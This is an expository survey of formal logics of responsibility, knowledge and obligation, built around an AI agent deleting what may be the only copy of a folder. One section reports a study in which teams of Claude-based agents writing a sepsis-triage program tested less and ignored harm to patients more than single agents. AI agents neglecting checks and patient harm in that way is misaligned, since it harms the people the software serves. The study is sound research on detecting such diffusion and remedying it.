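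Under these two definitions, in any game where two agents take turns and know all earlier moves, at least one agent is responsible for any outcome φ that was not inevitable. Some agent must have removed the last chance of avoiding φ. If that agent is not responsible for seeing to φ, then at some point in the game it could not guarantee φ. In such a game, the other agent could have guaranteed ¬φ at that point, and so is counterfactually responsible.

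### Frankfurt's objection

Counterfactual responsibility derives from the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Jiang and Naumov present this as Harry Frankfurt's definition of responsibility, but Frankfurt formulated the principle in 1969 to argue that it is false. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain act. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and will force him to act only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided the act, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

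A similar case can arise in variant A. Suppose an intruder has installed a program that will delete the folder if the agent starts to archive it, and the agent deletes the folder unprompted. Although its own command destroyed the data, the agent is not passively responsible, because none of its actions would have saved the data. It is not actively responsible either, because the loss was already settled and deliberative STIT excludes settled outcomes.

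Margery Bedford Naylor defended the principle in 1984 by arguing that Jones is responsible only for performing the act on his own. He could have avoided that, because Black would have forced him if he had not acted on his own. Critics answer that such an alternative is too slight to explain why Jones is responsible. David Copp defended the principle by arguing that blaming someone implies that they ought to have acted differently, and that they can only have been obliged to do what they could do.

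David Widerker and others posed a dilemma about how Black knows when to intervene. If some earlier sign guarantees what Jones will decide, the example assumes that his decision was already determined, and anyone who thinks responsibility requires open alternatives will deny that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee his decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Alfred Mele and David Robb responded with a case that needs no sign, in which a process in Jones's brain will produce the decision at a fixed time unless his own deliberation, which is not determined, produces the same decision at that time.

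The dilemma is worse for software. A monitor could predict a deterministic program's next command from its state, but then it is doubtful that the program ever had the choices that STIT models give it.

### But-for causes, NESS causes and pre-emption

Lawyers often use the but-for test, under which a defendant's act is a cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. This test keeps the other parties' actual behaviour fixed, whereas counterfactual responsibility requires that the agent had an action that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes two factories that each have 20 kilograms of pollutant, when 15 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. If they decide at the same time and only factory A dumps its pollutant, A is a but-for cause of the deaths. But A is not counterfactually responsible, because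 factory B could still have killed the fish if A had not dumped its pollutant.

If both factories dump their pollutant, neither is a but-for cause, because the other would have killed the fish anyway. Under the NESS test, which was designed for such cases, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without the act. Each factory's dumping was enough by itself, so both are causes under this test.

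STIT logic can express both tests if its models include action types and a relation that specifies which actions oppose which. Two people pushing a trolley in opposite directions oppose each other, although one of them may still succeed in moving it. An action's expected result is what it would bring about if unopposed. An agent has potential responsibility for an outcome if the outcome occurred, was not already settled, and was an expected result of the agent's action. The agent has strong responsibility if the but-for test is also met, and plain responsibility if the NESS test is also met. The expected-result condition offers a reason to treat the two parties differently at (delete, skip), because losing the data is the expected result of deleting a folder but not normally of skipping one.

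Both tests give the wrong result for the failed disk from the previous section, where the agent scheduled a deletion for midnight and the disk failed at eleven. The but-for test wrongly excludes the disk failure as a cause of the loss, because the midnight deletion would have destroyed the data anyway. The NESS test wrongly counts the scheduled command as a cause, because nothing could cancel it and it was enough to ensure the data would be gone by morning. This is a case of pre-emption, in which one cause acts before another can take effect.

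Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation that distinguishes the two. It uses a structural causal model, in which equations specify how each variable depends on others. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, give the most recent version, under which X = x is a cause of φ if three conditions hold:

- X = x and φ are both true.
- Changing X would make φ false while some set W of other variables keeps its actual values.
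- No smaller part of X would satisfy the first two conditions.

If W is empty, X = x is a but-for cause. For the failed disk, let W contain one variable, whether the midnight deletion ran, and hold it at its actual value, "no". The data would then survive if the disk had not failed, so the failure is a cause. The deletion command is not a cause, because the disk would still fail without it, whatever else is held fixed.

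By the same definition, the agent caused the data loss in the example of the intruder's program, despite being unable to prevent it. If we hold the program's actual inactivity fixed, the data survive unless the agent deletes them.

These results depend on the choice of variables. If the failed-disk model had a single variable with the values "schedule deletion" and "archive elsewhere", the agent's choice would be a but-for cause of the loss, since archiving elsewhere would have saved the data. Determining whether the command itself caused the loss requires separate variables for issuing the command and for archiving.

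### Degrees of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Halpern extended this approach to degrees. On their definition, an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on what the agent did. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before a supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, every supporter's vote is already decisive and each has a degree of 1. Several agents can each have a degree of 1, as the agent and the backup program do at (delete, skip), so the degrees do not add up to a fixed total.

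Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, divide responsibility for a harm among the agents. They use a NESS-style test to decide whether an agent is responsible at all, and the Shapley value from game theory to decide how much. To calculate the shares, they suppose that the agents commit to their actual strategies one at a time, while those who have not yet committed do their best to avoid the harm. An agent's share is the increase in the probability of harm when that agent commits, averaged over all possible orders.

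In their example, two self-driving vehicles approach an icy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The probability of a crash is therefore:

- 0.12 if both brake
- 0.6 if only the second brakes
- 0.2 if only the first brakes
- 1 if neither brakes

The first vehicle's share is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the vehicles could have avoided. The first vehicle has the larger share because its braking would have reduced the risk more.

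At (delete, skip), the same method gives the agent and the backup program one half each. If attempts to copy the folder fail one time in ten, the agent's share rises to 0.55 and the program's falls to 0.45. The shares depend on the strategies, not luck, so two vehicles that take the same risk have the same shares even if only one of them crashes.

Mu and Najib build these degrees into a logic for specifying what agents can achieve and with what probability. They show that checking one of its formulas against a model takes memory that grows only polynomially. They do not claim to give a definitive account of responsibility, and there may not be a single best measure. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021), Hiller, Israel and Heitzig treat raising the probability of harm as a ground for responsibility separate from causing the harm. They found conflicts between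 intuitively attractive axioms that set upper and lower limits on an individual's contribution.

### Gaps and diffusion

A decision procedure has a responsibility gap if it allows a bad outcome for which no single agent is responsible. It has diffusion of responsibility if it allows a bad outcome for which several agents are responsible. (Philosophers also use "responsibility gap" for a different problem, between people and learning machines.) Under counterfactual responsibility, the example of two factories with 20 kilograms each has a gap when the factories decide at the same time, and the disk example has diffusion at (delete, skip).

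Two results from 2025 show how restrictive it is to rule out responsibility gaps and diffusion. Both concern counterfactual responsibility and cover every outcome, not just the bad ones. A procedure therefore has no gap if every outcome has at least one responsible agent, and no diffusion if no outcome has more than one. An elected dictatorship is a procedure in which, however events unfold, some agent at some point gains the power to impose any of the possible outcomes. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, proved that a yes-or-no procedure whose participants know all earlier moves has no gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. An elected dictatorship has no gap because the agent who can impose either answer could have prevented whichever one results.

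The equivalence fails when there are three possible outcomes. Suppose one agent either chooses x or hands the decision to a second agent, who chooses y or z. For each outcome, some agent could have prevented it. But if the first agent chooses x, no single agent ever had the power to impose whichever of the three it wanted.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, proved that when agents take turns and know all earlier moves, any procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. If such a procedure has only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start. However, a procedure with a dictator can still have diffusion. Under the US Constitution, Congress is a dictator in this sense because it can reject a bill outright or pass it over a veto. But if the President vetoes a bill and Congress does not override the veto, both are responsible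 for the bill's failure because each could have made it law.

If only bad outcomes matter, designers have more freedom. *Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov 2026) gives the example of three self-driving cars at a junction that collide only if all three slow down or all three keep their speed. If they choose at the same time, no single car can prevent a collision, so there is a gap. If they choose in turn, the second and third cars can each prevent a collision, so there is diffusion. If the first two choose at the same time and the third then responds, only the third is responsible for a collision.

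Changing the order in which the two parties act cannot help with the disk, because diffusion already exists when they act at once. Removing the backup program, as in variant A, eliminates the diffusion but also removes a safeguard, so a procedure without diffusion can be less safe than one with it.

Checking a large procedure for diffusion or gaps is also hard. For procedures described by a logical formula instead of a full list of outcomes, Jiang and Naumov proved that testing for diffusion is Π₂-complete and testing for gaps is Π₃-complete. Π₂ and Π₃ are levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP, so neither problem has an efficient general test unless P = NP.

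### Responsibility for a gap

An agent may be responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for an outcome. While Beach's petition was pending, the Montana legislature considered a bill to let the Governor grant clemency without the Board. Shi models this as a game in which the legislature moves first. If the legislature rejects the bill and the Board denies Beach's petition, nobody is responsible for his staying in prison, either counterfactually or by seeing to it. The legislature is second-order responsible for this gap because it could have prevented it by passing the bill, which would have made the Governor responsible for whatever followed.

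There can be gaps at the second order too. Jiang and Naumov describe three factories with 20 kilograms of pollutant each, which decide in the order A, B, C. If A holds back and B dumps, B is second-order responsible, because by holding back B would have ensured that C was counterfactually responsible if the fish died. If A dumps, no one is responsible at the first or second order, because even if A had held back, B could have created a gap. A is then third-order responsible for allowing the second-order gap. They prove that if n agents each act once in a fixed order, every bad outcome has someone responsible at order n or lower.

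The alternative is to hold a group responsible, usually the smallest group whose members could together have prevented the outcome. If A holds back and both B and C dump, that group is B and C, so responsibility is diffused again. Higher-order responsibility picks out B alone, but its connection with the harm weakens as the order rises. Third-order responsibility for dead fish is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for their deaths. The theorem does not show that this is a reason for blame.

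### Teams of AI agents that check less

In social psychology, diffusion of responsibility occurs when people who would intervene if alone fail to do so when others are present. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for this pattern in teams of AI agents built on five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but the two targets were incompatible. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

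The teams' programs caught fewer cases, by about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and only 1 to 5 for the other two. More capable models did not always have larger shortfalls. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest shortfall, at 3 points.

Another language model then read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and found that Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to test the assembled program, notice harm to patients, and attempt a fix once they had noticed it. Across all five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after controlling for whether any agent had done these three things. The recommender task gave weaker evidence, because these behaviours consistently explained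 part of the difference only for Opus 4.7.

Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, a coder with the authority to change any file. The safety lead resembles the elected dictator in Naumov and Tao's theorem. However, Srinivasan and colleagues note that the theorem does not predict their findings, because it concerns a different notion of diffusion.

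Formal diffusion depends on what each agent could have prevented, while behavioural diffusion depends on whether agents act differently in a team than they would alone. Either can occur without the other. At (delete, skip), formal diffusion occurs even if the agent and the backup program would have done the same on their own. Conversely, a coder in a team may ignore a fault it would have fixed alone. If its colleagues could have overwritten any fix, the coder could not have guaranteed a safe program, so it is not counterfactually responsible for the harm.

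## What it is to do something knowingly

None of the definitions so far depends on what an agent knows. Epistemic STIT adds the knowledge operator K, which distinguishes an agent that destroys data knowingly from one that does so in ignorance. In *Logics of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) traces epistemic STIT to 2006 work by Andreas Herzig and Nicolas Troquard and uses it to determine when ignorance excuses an agent.

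### Knowledge at an index

In epistemic STIT, the accessibility relation for knowledge connects indices. Write m/h ~ m′/h′ when agent a cannot tell the two indices apart. Then:

Kφ is true at m/h if and only if φ is true at every index m′/h′ such that m/h ~ m′/h′.

The relation sorts all indices into information sets, and the agent knows whatever is true at every index in its current set. Because an index includes a history, an agent can know things about its own choice. The disk agent can usually distinguish a history on which it deletes from one on which it archives, although both pass through the same moment.

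An agent knowingly sees to it that φ when K[a]φ is true, meaning that its choice guarantees φ at every index in its information set. It does so unknowingly when [a]φ is true but K[a]φ is false. Broersen, who introduced the distinction in 2008, thought that people do far more unknowingly than knowingly. For example, someone who sends an email causes many things they never hear about.

Ramírez Abarca illustrates the difference with a bomb squad. Luther and Benji are each working on a bomb, and each must cut either a red or a green wire at the same moment. A red wire is safe only if their colleague Ethan has already activated a cancelling mechanism in that bomb's detonator, and Ethan has done so only for Benji's bomb. In the first version, Luther does not know what Ethan did. He cuts the red wire because it offers better odds, and his bomb explodes. In the second, Luther secretly works for the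 bombers, has found out what Ethan did, and cuts the same wire. He sees to the explosion in both versions, but does so knowingly only in the second.

### Knowing, finding out and being able

Reversing the operators in K[a]φ gives [a]Kφ, which means that the agent's choice guarantees that it knows φ. The difference is clearest when an action takes effect one step later. The formula Xφ means "φ is true at the next moment". Suppose the agent in variant B has a third option, searching the company's other machines for a duplicate, and that there is none. If φ is "the folder is the only copy", searching guarantees that the agent will know φ, so [a]XKφ is true. But K[a]Xφ is false, because when the agent starts the search it cannot rule out that a duplicate exists.

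Conversely, an agent in variant A may know that its deletion will destroy the data but keep no memory from one step to the next. It destroys the data knowingly but afterwards does not know that they are gone. Ramírez Abarca excludes such agents with a "no forget" condition, KXφ → XKφ.

An agent can know that it could do something without being able to do it knowingly. Suppose the agent can delete one of two folders, and knows that exactly one of them has a duplicate but not which. It knows that one of its choices would free space without losing data, so K◇[a]φ is true. But it doesn't know which choice is safe, so it can't do this knowingly, and ◇K[a]φ is false. A player who has to pick the queen of diamonds from face-down cards is in the same position.

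### Before, during and after a choice

Game theorists distinguish what a player knows before choosing (*ex ante*), after choosing but before learning what the others chose (*ex interim*), and after all choices are revealed (*ex post*). Ramírez Abarca expresses these in STIT, using Y for "at the previous moment" and Ags for the group of all agents:

- *Ex ante*, □K□Xφ: whatever anyone chooses, the agent knows that φ will be true next regardless of those choices.
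- *Ex interim*, K[a]Xφ: the agent knows that its own choice guarantees φ.
- *Ex post*, XKY[Ags]Xφ: at the next moment, the agent knows that everyone's choices together guaranteed φ.

In the original disk example at (delete, skip), the agent knows *ex ante* that the data will be lost only if it deletes the folder. It knows *ex interim* that space will be free. If it can see the results, it knows *ex post* that the data are gone. Each formula implies the next, so an agent loses no knowledge from one stage to the next.

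Only the *ex interim* formula expresses knowingly doing something. Suppose a check right after the deletion shows the agent in variant B that it has destroyed the only copy. It now knows that it saw to the loss, but it did not do so knowingly. An earlier logic by Lorini and colleagues could not represent this case, because in that logic an agent that knows *ex post* that it saw to something must also have known it *ex interim*. *Ex post* knowledge can also be incomplete. In the bomb example, the blast is so powerful that an ignorant Luther learns only that at least one of the bombs went off.

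### Own action and uniformity

Logicians often restrict the indistinguishability relation further. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, impose two conditions on it. The own-action condition is that if an agent cannot tell m/h from m′/h′, it also cannot tell m′/h′ from any other index in the same choice cell as m/h. Information sets therefore consist of whole choice cells, and the agent cannot distinguish between histories that its own choice leaves open. The corresponding axiom is:

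Kφ → [a]φ

An agent then knows no more than its own choice guarantees. As Ramírez Abarca and Broersen point out, knowing something becomes the same as knowingly doing it. [a]Kφ is also equivalent to both, since all three are true exactly when φ is true throughout the information set. Finding out remains different, because the search for a duplicate produces knowledge only at the next moment.

The own-action axiom rules out some ordinary knowledge. Suppose the disk agent has read the backup program's settings and knows that the program will skip the folder, although the program could still copy it. If the agent deletes the folder, it knows that the data will be lost. The axiom would then imply that the agent guarantees the loss by itself, which is false because (delete, copy) was still possible. Ramírez Abarca dropped the axiom from the 2023 logic of knowledge for this kind of reason, so that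 Luther can know what Benji is about to do. But even without the axiom, K[a]φ is false here because [a]φ is false. A person in the agent's position would be aware that the loss was practically certain, which is enough for knowledge under the Model Penal Code. Knowingly seeing to a result is therefore narrower than the legal concept of knowingly causing it.

The other condition, uniformity of historical possibility, is that situations that look the same offer the same actions. If an agent cannot tell m/h from m′/h′, then for every history through m there is a history through m′ that it cannot tell from it. Suppose archiving were possible only when the folder was the only copy. An agent that noticed the option was missing could infer that a duplicate existed, so the two situations would not look the same after all. The axiom is:

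◇Kφ → K◇φ

If the agent could have acted so as to know φ, it already knows that φ is possible. With this axiom, an agent that can do something knowingly also knows that it can. Suppose ◇K[a]φ is true. In S5, an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it, so ◇KK[a]φ is true, and the axiom gives K◇K[a]φ. Under uniformity, Ramírez Abarca's definition of knowing how to bring about φ at the next moment therefore reduces to ◇K[a]Xφ. The agent with two folders does not know how to free space safely, although it knows that there is a way.

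### Action types or indistinguishable indices

Horty and Pacuit represent the same idea with action types. In their models, the agent cannot tell certain moments apart, and each choice cell has a label such as "delete" or "archive". An agent knowingly sees to φ if the type of action it performs would guarantee φ at every moment it cannot tell from the actual one. The same types must be available at all of those moments. This correctly implies that the agent in variant B does not knowingly destroy the data, because deleting the folder would not destroy the data if there were a duplicate.

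Ramírez Abarca and Broersen had two main objections. The first was that plain K cannot express that an agent knows what it is currently doing, because indistinguishability holds between moments and K therefore covers only what is settled. Horty and Pacuit need a separate operator for this knowledge. The second was that no finite set of axioms could express the requirement that indistinguishable moments offer the same types. Ramírez Abarca reports that Duijf and colleagues later refuted this by finding a single formula that expresses the requirement: if an agent could knowingly see to φ in Horty and Pacuit's sense, it knows that it could see to φ.

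A more substantial difference is that an agent in Horty and Pacuit's models always knows which type of action it is performing. Ramírez Abarca considers a case in which Ethan cannot tell the two detonators apart, so he knows that he has activated one of the mechanisms but not which. Similarly, the disk agent might run a faulty tool whose "archive" command deletes the folder. If the type of its action is "delete", the agent knows that it is deleting and has no excuse. A modeller who uses indistinguishable indices can put the deletion and a successful archiving in the same information set.

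A defender of types could instead label the action "run the archive command", which the agent knows it is doing. This works only if the modeller first decides which descriptions of an action the agent can recognise. The labels then depend on a judgement about what the agent knows, although they were meant to help analyse that knowledge.

### Deleting what may be the only copy

Variant B requires two moments, one where the folder is the only copy and one where it is a duplicate.

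| | Folder is the only copy | Folder is a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes | Data lost | Data survive |
| Agent archives | Data survive | Data survive |

The agent knows what it is doing but not which moment it is at, so each row of the table is an information set. Let φ be "the data are lost". Ramírez Abarca defines the two forms of informational responsibility as follows:

- Active: K[a]φ ∧ ◇K[a]¬φ. The agent knowingly sees to φ and could have knowingly prevented it.
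- Passive: φ ∧ K¬[a]¬φ ∧ ◇K[a]¬φ. φ is true, and the agent knows that it is not preventing φ and could have knowingly prevented it.

Suppose the agent deletes the only copy. It sees to the loss, because the data are gone on every history its choice leaves open. It could have prevented the loss knowingly, because it knows that archiving is safe at either moment. But K[a]φ is false, because the data survive at the other index in the top row. So the agent is not actively responsible in the informational sense.

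The agent also does not know that it is failing to prevent the loss. If the folder is a duplicate, it is settled that the data will survive, and an agent sees to everything that is settled. So for all the agent knows, it is seeing to it that the data survive. K¬[a]¬φ is therefore false, and passive informational responsibility fails too. Using deliberative STIT in the definition would not help. The agent would then know that it was not preventing the loss, but it could not have knowingly prevented it, because for all it knew, there was no loss to prevent.

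In the original case, by contrast, the agent is passively responsible in the informational sense. At (delete, skip), the data are lost, and the agent knows that deleting the folder does not guarantee their survival and that archiving it would. This holds even if the agent had good reason to expect the backup program to copy the folder. So an agent is informationally responsible for the loss if it gambled on a backup program, but not if it gambled on a duplicate existing. The cases differ only in whether the agent is uncertain about another agent's present choice or about a fact that is already settled, which seems a poor reason to excuse one agent and not the other.

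The knowledge operator can express part of what is missing. In variant B, ¬K¬[a]φ is true, meaning that the agent cannot rule out that it is destroying the data. Ramírez Abarca uses a formula of this kind for a gambler who, for all he knows, is winning. An S5 agent knows what it does not know, so the agent in variant B knows that it may be destroying the data. But the formula is true whether the chance of loss is one in a million or 95 per cent. If it were sufficient for informational responsibility, agents would be responsible for every risk they could not rule out.

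### Belief and probability

To represent how likely an agent thinks an outcome is, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, give each agent a function μ that assigns probabilities to sets of indices. An agent believes φ when:

μ(φ | the agent's information set) = 1

Unlike knowledge, belief can be false. In their example, a patient who needs urgent surgery has eaten a full meal an hour before admission, but a mistaken chart shows an empty stomach. An anaesthetist gives a drug that is fatal after a meal, and the patient dies. In Ramírez Abarca's 2023 version, the anaesthetist's information set contains two indices. She gives probability ¼ to the index where the patient has not eaten and 0 to the actual index, where the patient has eaten. The conditional probability that the patient has not eaten is ¼ ÷ (¼ + 0) = 1, so she falsely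 believes it. She caused the death, but her belief is a reason to excuse her, and the knowledge operator K alone could not have expressed that belief.

The 2021 logic also contains conditional beliefs, which describe what an agent would believe if it learned something new. Ordinary conditional probability is undefined when the new information had probability 0, so Ramírez Abarca and Broersen take conditional probability as basic instead of deriving it by division. An agent can then revise its beliefs even after learning something to which it had given probability 0. In variant B, if the agent had learned that the folder was the only copy, it would have believed that deleting the folder destroyed the data. This conditional belief distinguishes it from an agent that does not understand what deletion does.

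Belief in this sense still requires probability 1, so, like knowledge, it cannot grade risks. An agent that thinks it 95 per cent likely that the folder is the only copy does not believe that deleting it will destroy the data. But the probability of loss can be calculated from the function μ. If the agent gives probability p to the folder being the only copy, whichever action it takes, then the probability of loss given its information is p if it deletes the folder and 0 if it archives it. An operator for "the agent gives φ a probability of at least c", similar to Broersen's operator for chances of success, can distinguish a large p from a small one. The probability of loss is the same at every index in the information set, so the agent also knows how large a risk it is running. Whether the risk is reckless depends on what would justify running it, which is a question about the agent's duties.

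### Agents that know every consequence

Under logical omniscience, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, and this affects verdicts about particular acts. Suppose the agent in variant B has read an inventory of ten thousand stored folders, knows that the inventory is complete, and could work out from it that no duplicate of this folder exists. No index compatible with the inventory contains a duplicate, so in the logic the agent knows that the folder is the only copy and destroys the data knowingly, even though a real program may never have compared the folder with the inventory.

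Assuming that an agent is omniscient can also hide a loss. Suppose an agent encrypts the folder, keeps the public key and destroys the private key needed to read the files. In common encryption systems, the private key follows mathematically from the public one, even if calculating it would take longer than anyone could wait. An omniscient agent therefore still knows the private key and can still knowingly recover the data, although for practical purposes the data are gone.

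Another problem with S5 knowledge is its assumption that agents always know what they do not know, which Ramírez Abarca calls highly controversial. The reckless administrator in variant B suspects that the folder is the only copy, while the negligent one never considers the possibility. The logic implies that both know that they do not know whether a duplicate exists, so the same model describes both.

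Awareness logic, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed in 1988, can distinguish the administrators. It adds a list of the sentences the agent is aware of at each index, and counts an agent as explicitly knowing φ only if Kφ is true and φ is on the list. The negligent administrator's list lacks "the folder is the only copy". But the lists can contain any sentences, so someone has to justify each entry. Natural restrictions on the lists also bring back some of the problem. For example, if being aware of a sentence means being aware of its parts, an agent that explicitly knows φ and φ → ψ also explicitly knows ψ. Nor does awareness help with the inventory if the agent has considered whether the folder is the only copy but has not worked out the answer.

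Justification logic deals with this better because it records how an agent could have reached a conclusion. Instead of Kφ, it uses formulas such as t:φ, which means "t is a justification for φ". If s justifies φ → ψ and t justifies φ, then the combined term s·t justifies ψ, so a longer derivation needs a longer term. Grigory Olkhovikov and Heinrich Wansing combined this approach with STIT. In their logic, an agent proves φ by seeing to it that a proof of φ is publicly available. An agent that has never compared the folder with the inventory has not produced the proof, even though one exists. But to apply this to a particular deletion, an investigator needs evidence of which inferences the agent made and a limit on how long a derivation can be before the agent no longer counts as knowing its conclusion.

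Hyperintensional operators avoid omniscience because they can distinguish between sentences that are true in exactly the same possible worlds. One method adds impossible worlds, where a mathematical truth can be false, so that an agent can fail to know the private key. Another gives each sentence a subject matter as well as a set of worlds, and requires the agent to grasp the subject matter. Both methods can model an agent that knows one sentence but not a logically equivalent one. But logicians then have to decide which equivalences an agent should still recognise. If it recognises none, knowing one thing never implies knowing another, and the logic cannot show that an agent that knew there was no backup also knew that deletion would destroy the data.

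## Obligation, and the law's guilty states of mind

Whether an agent was wrong to risk deleting what may be the only copy of a folder depends on what it ought to have done. Horty derives an agent's obligations by comparing the actions available to it. Broersen starts from rules and defines an obligation by what counts as breaking it, which gives him separate formulas for several of criminal law's guilty states of mind.

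### Valuing histories and comparing actions

Horty assigns every history a number that measures how good that course of events is for all the agents together. He leaves open whether the number is a total, an average or something that also reflects how benefits are distributed. In his theory, an agent ought to see to whatever all its best actions guarantee. Finding the best actions requires ranking actions whose results partly depend on other agents.

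Horty ranks them by dominance. Call each combination of simultaneous choices by the other agents a state. Action L′ is at least as good as action L if, in every state, every history that L′ leaves open has at least as high a value as every history that L leaves open. L′ dominates L if L′ is at least as good as L but L is not at least as good as L′. An action is optimal if no available action dominates it. When the agent has finitely many actions, the definition of obligation is:

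⊙[a]φ, "a ought to see to it that φ", is true at m/h if and only if φ is true on every history in every action that is optimal for a at m.

Suppose freeing space without losing the data is worth 1, losing the data is worth −10, and archiving is worth 0. In variant A, deletion always loses the data, so archiving dominates and the agent ought to archive. In the original case, deleting is better than archiving if the backup program copies the folder and worse if the program skips it. Neither action dominates, so the agent has no obligation to choose one over the other. This holds even at (delete, skip), because in Horty's theory an agent's obligations do not depend on what others happen to choose at the same moment.

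The actions have to be compared state by state. Suppose instead that the data are worthless, that deleting is always worth 1 more than archiving, and that skipping the folder saves the backup program work worth 5. If the program skips the folder, deleting is worth 6 and archiving 5. If it doesn't, deleting is worth 1 and archiving 0. Deleting is better whatever the program does, so it is the better action by the sure-thing principle. A comparison of all the histories at once would show no dominance, because the best result of archiving beats the worst result of deleting.

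### Three bets on a hidden coin

Horty later devised three puzzles to show that these obligations go wrong when an agent lacks information. In each, one agent places a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and hides it from a second agent, who can bet on heads, bet on tails or decline. A correct bet wins €10 and a wrong bet wins nothing. The puzzles differ only in what the second agent gets for declining.

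| Payoff for declining | What dominance implies | What seems right |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | The agent ought to bet | It need not bet, since it might win nothing |
| €10 | It has no obligation to decline | It ought to decline, since declining wins €10 for certain |
| €0 | It ought to win | It cannot have a duty to win, since it does not know how |

In the €5 puzzle, the only optimal action is to bet on whichever side of the coin is up. Either way the agent ought to bet, so it knows that it ought to bet. In the €10 puzzle, the correct bet and declining are both optimal, so declining is not obligatory. In the €0 puzzle, the agent knows that it ought to win, but this doesn't help it choose, because it doesn't know which action will win.

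Horty solved the puzzles with a new kind of ought based on the action types he had introduced with Pacuit. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca instead distinguished two senses of "ought": the objective ought, which is Horty's original one and depends on the facts, and the subjective ought, which depends on what the agent can know. For the subjective ought, L′ must be at least as good as L at every moment the agent cannot tell from the actual one, and in every state at those moments. An agent subjectively ought to see to φ if every action that is optimal by this standard guarantees φ at all those moments.

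In the €5 puzzle, each bet beats declining on one side of the coin and loses to it on the other. No action is therefore subjectively better than another, and the agent has no subjective obligation to bet. In the €10 puzzle, declining does at least as well as either bet on both sides, so the agent subjectively ought to decline. In the €0 puzzle, the agent has no subjective obligation to win, because no action wins on both sides. It subjectively ought to bet, however, because either bet does at least as well as declining on both sides and better on one. This is sensible, since the agent has nothing to lose. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen list declining as subjectively optimal in this puzzle, but it is not optimal by their own definition.

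If an agent subjectively ought to see to something, it can do so knowingly, and it knows that it has the obligation. Neither is true of objective oughts. The puzzles also show that neither ought implies the other. But if the agent has finitely many actions, the two oughts never require opposite things, because at least one action is optimal in both senses. If an objectively optimal action is not subjectively optimal, some subjectively optimal action dominates it. The dominating action is at least as good at every moment the agent cannot rule out, including the actual one, so it is objectively optimal too.

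### Variant B in numbers

In variant B, the values depend on a fact that the agent does not know.

| | Folder is the only copy | Folder is a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes | −10 | 1 |
| Agent archives | 0 | 0 |

Objectively, the agent ought to archive the folder if it is the only copy and delete it if it is a duplicate. Subjectively, neither action dominates, so the agent has no obligation to choose either. This holds even if the folder is almost certainly the only copy, because dominance ignores probabilities. Archiving fails to dominate if there is even one possibility in which deletion is better.

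The 2021 logic of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen fills this gap with an ought based on expected utility. For each action, it takes the histories that the agent cannot tell from those in the action, multiplies the value of each by the probability that the agent gives it, and adds up the results. The agent ought to see to whatever is guaranteed by every action with the highest total. If the agent gives probability q to the folder being a duplicate, whichever action it takes, then:

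- Expected utility of deleting = q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−10) = 11q − 10
- Expected utility of archiving = 0

Deleting is better if q is above 10/11 (about 0.91), and archiving is better if q is below it. At q = 0.9 deleting has an expected utility of −0.1, so the agent ought to archive. At q = 0.95 it is 0.45, so the agent ought to delete. The original case has the same threshold if q is the probability that the backup program copies the folder. Expected utility therefore treats a gamble on a duplicate and a gamble on the backup program the same way, although the definitions of informational responsibility distinguished them.

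Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use the anaesthetist with the mistaken chart to show how this ought can support an excuse. Giving the drug is worth 1 if the patient's stomach is empty and −1 if it is not, and withholding it is worth 0. The subjective ought requires neither action, as in variant B. In the 2021 version, she is not certain that the stomach is empty, but she thinks it much more likely than not. On expected utility she therefore ought to give the drug, and she knows this. The stomach is not in fact empty, so objectively she ought to withhold it. This shows that an expected-utility ought can conflict directly with an objective ought. She has an excuse because she did what she ought to have done given her beliefs.

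This excuse is weak if the agent's beliefs are unjustified. According to the formula, an agent that is 99 per cent sure of a duplicate for no good reason ought to delete the folder. The threshold also depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If losing the data were worth −100, the threshold would rise to 100/101, or about 0.99. Someone has to supply these values or derive them from a source such as the reward used to train the system.

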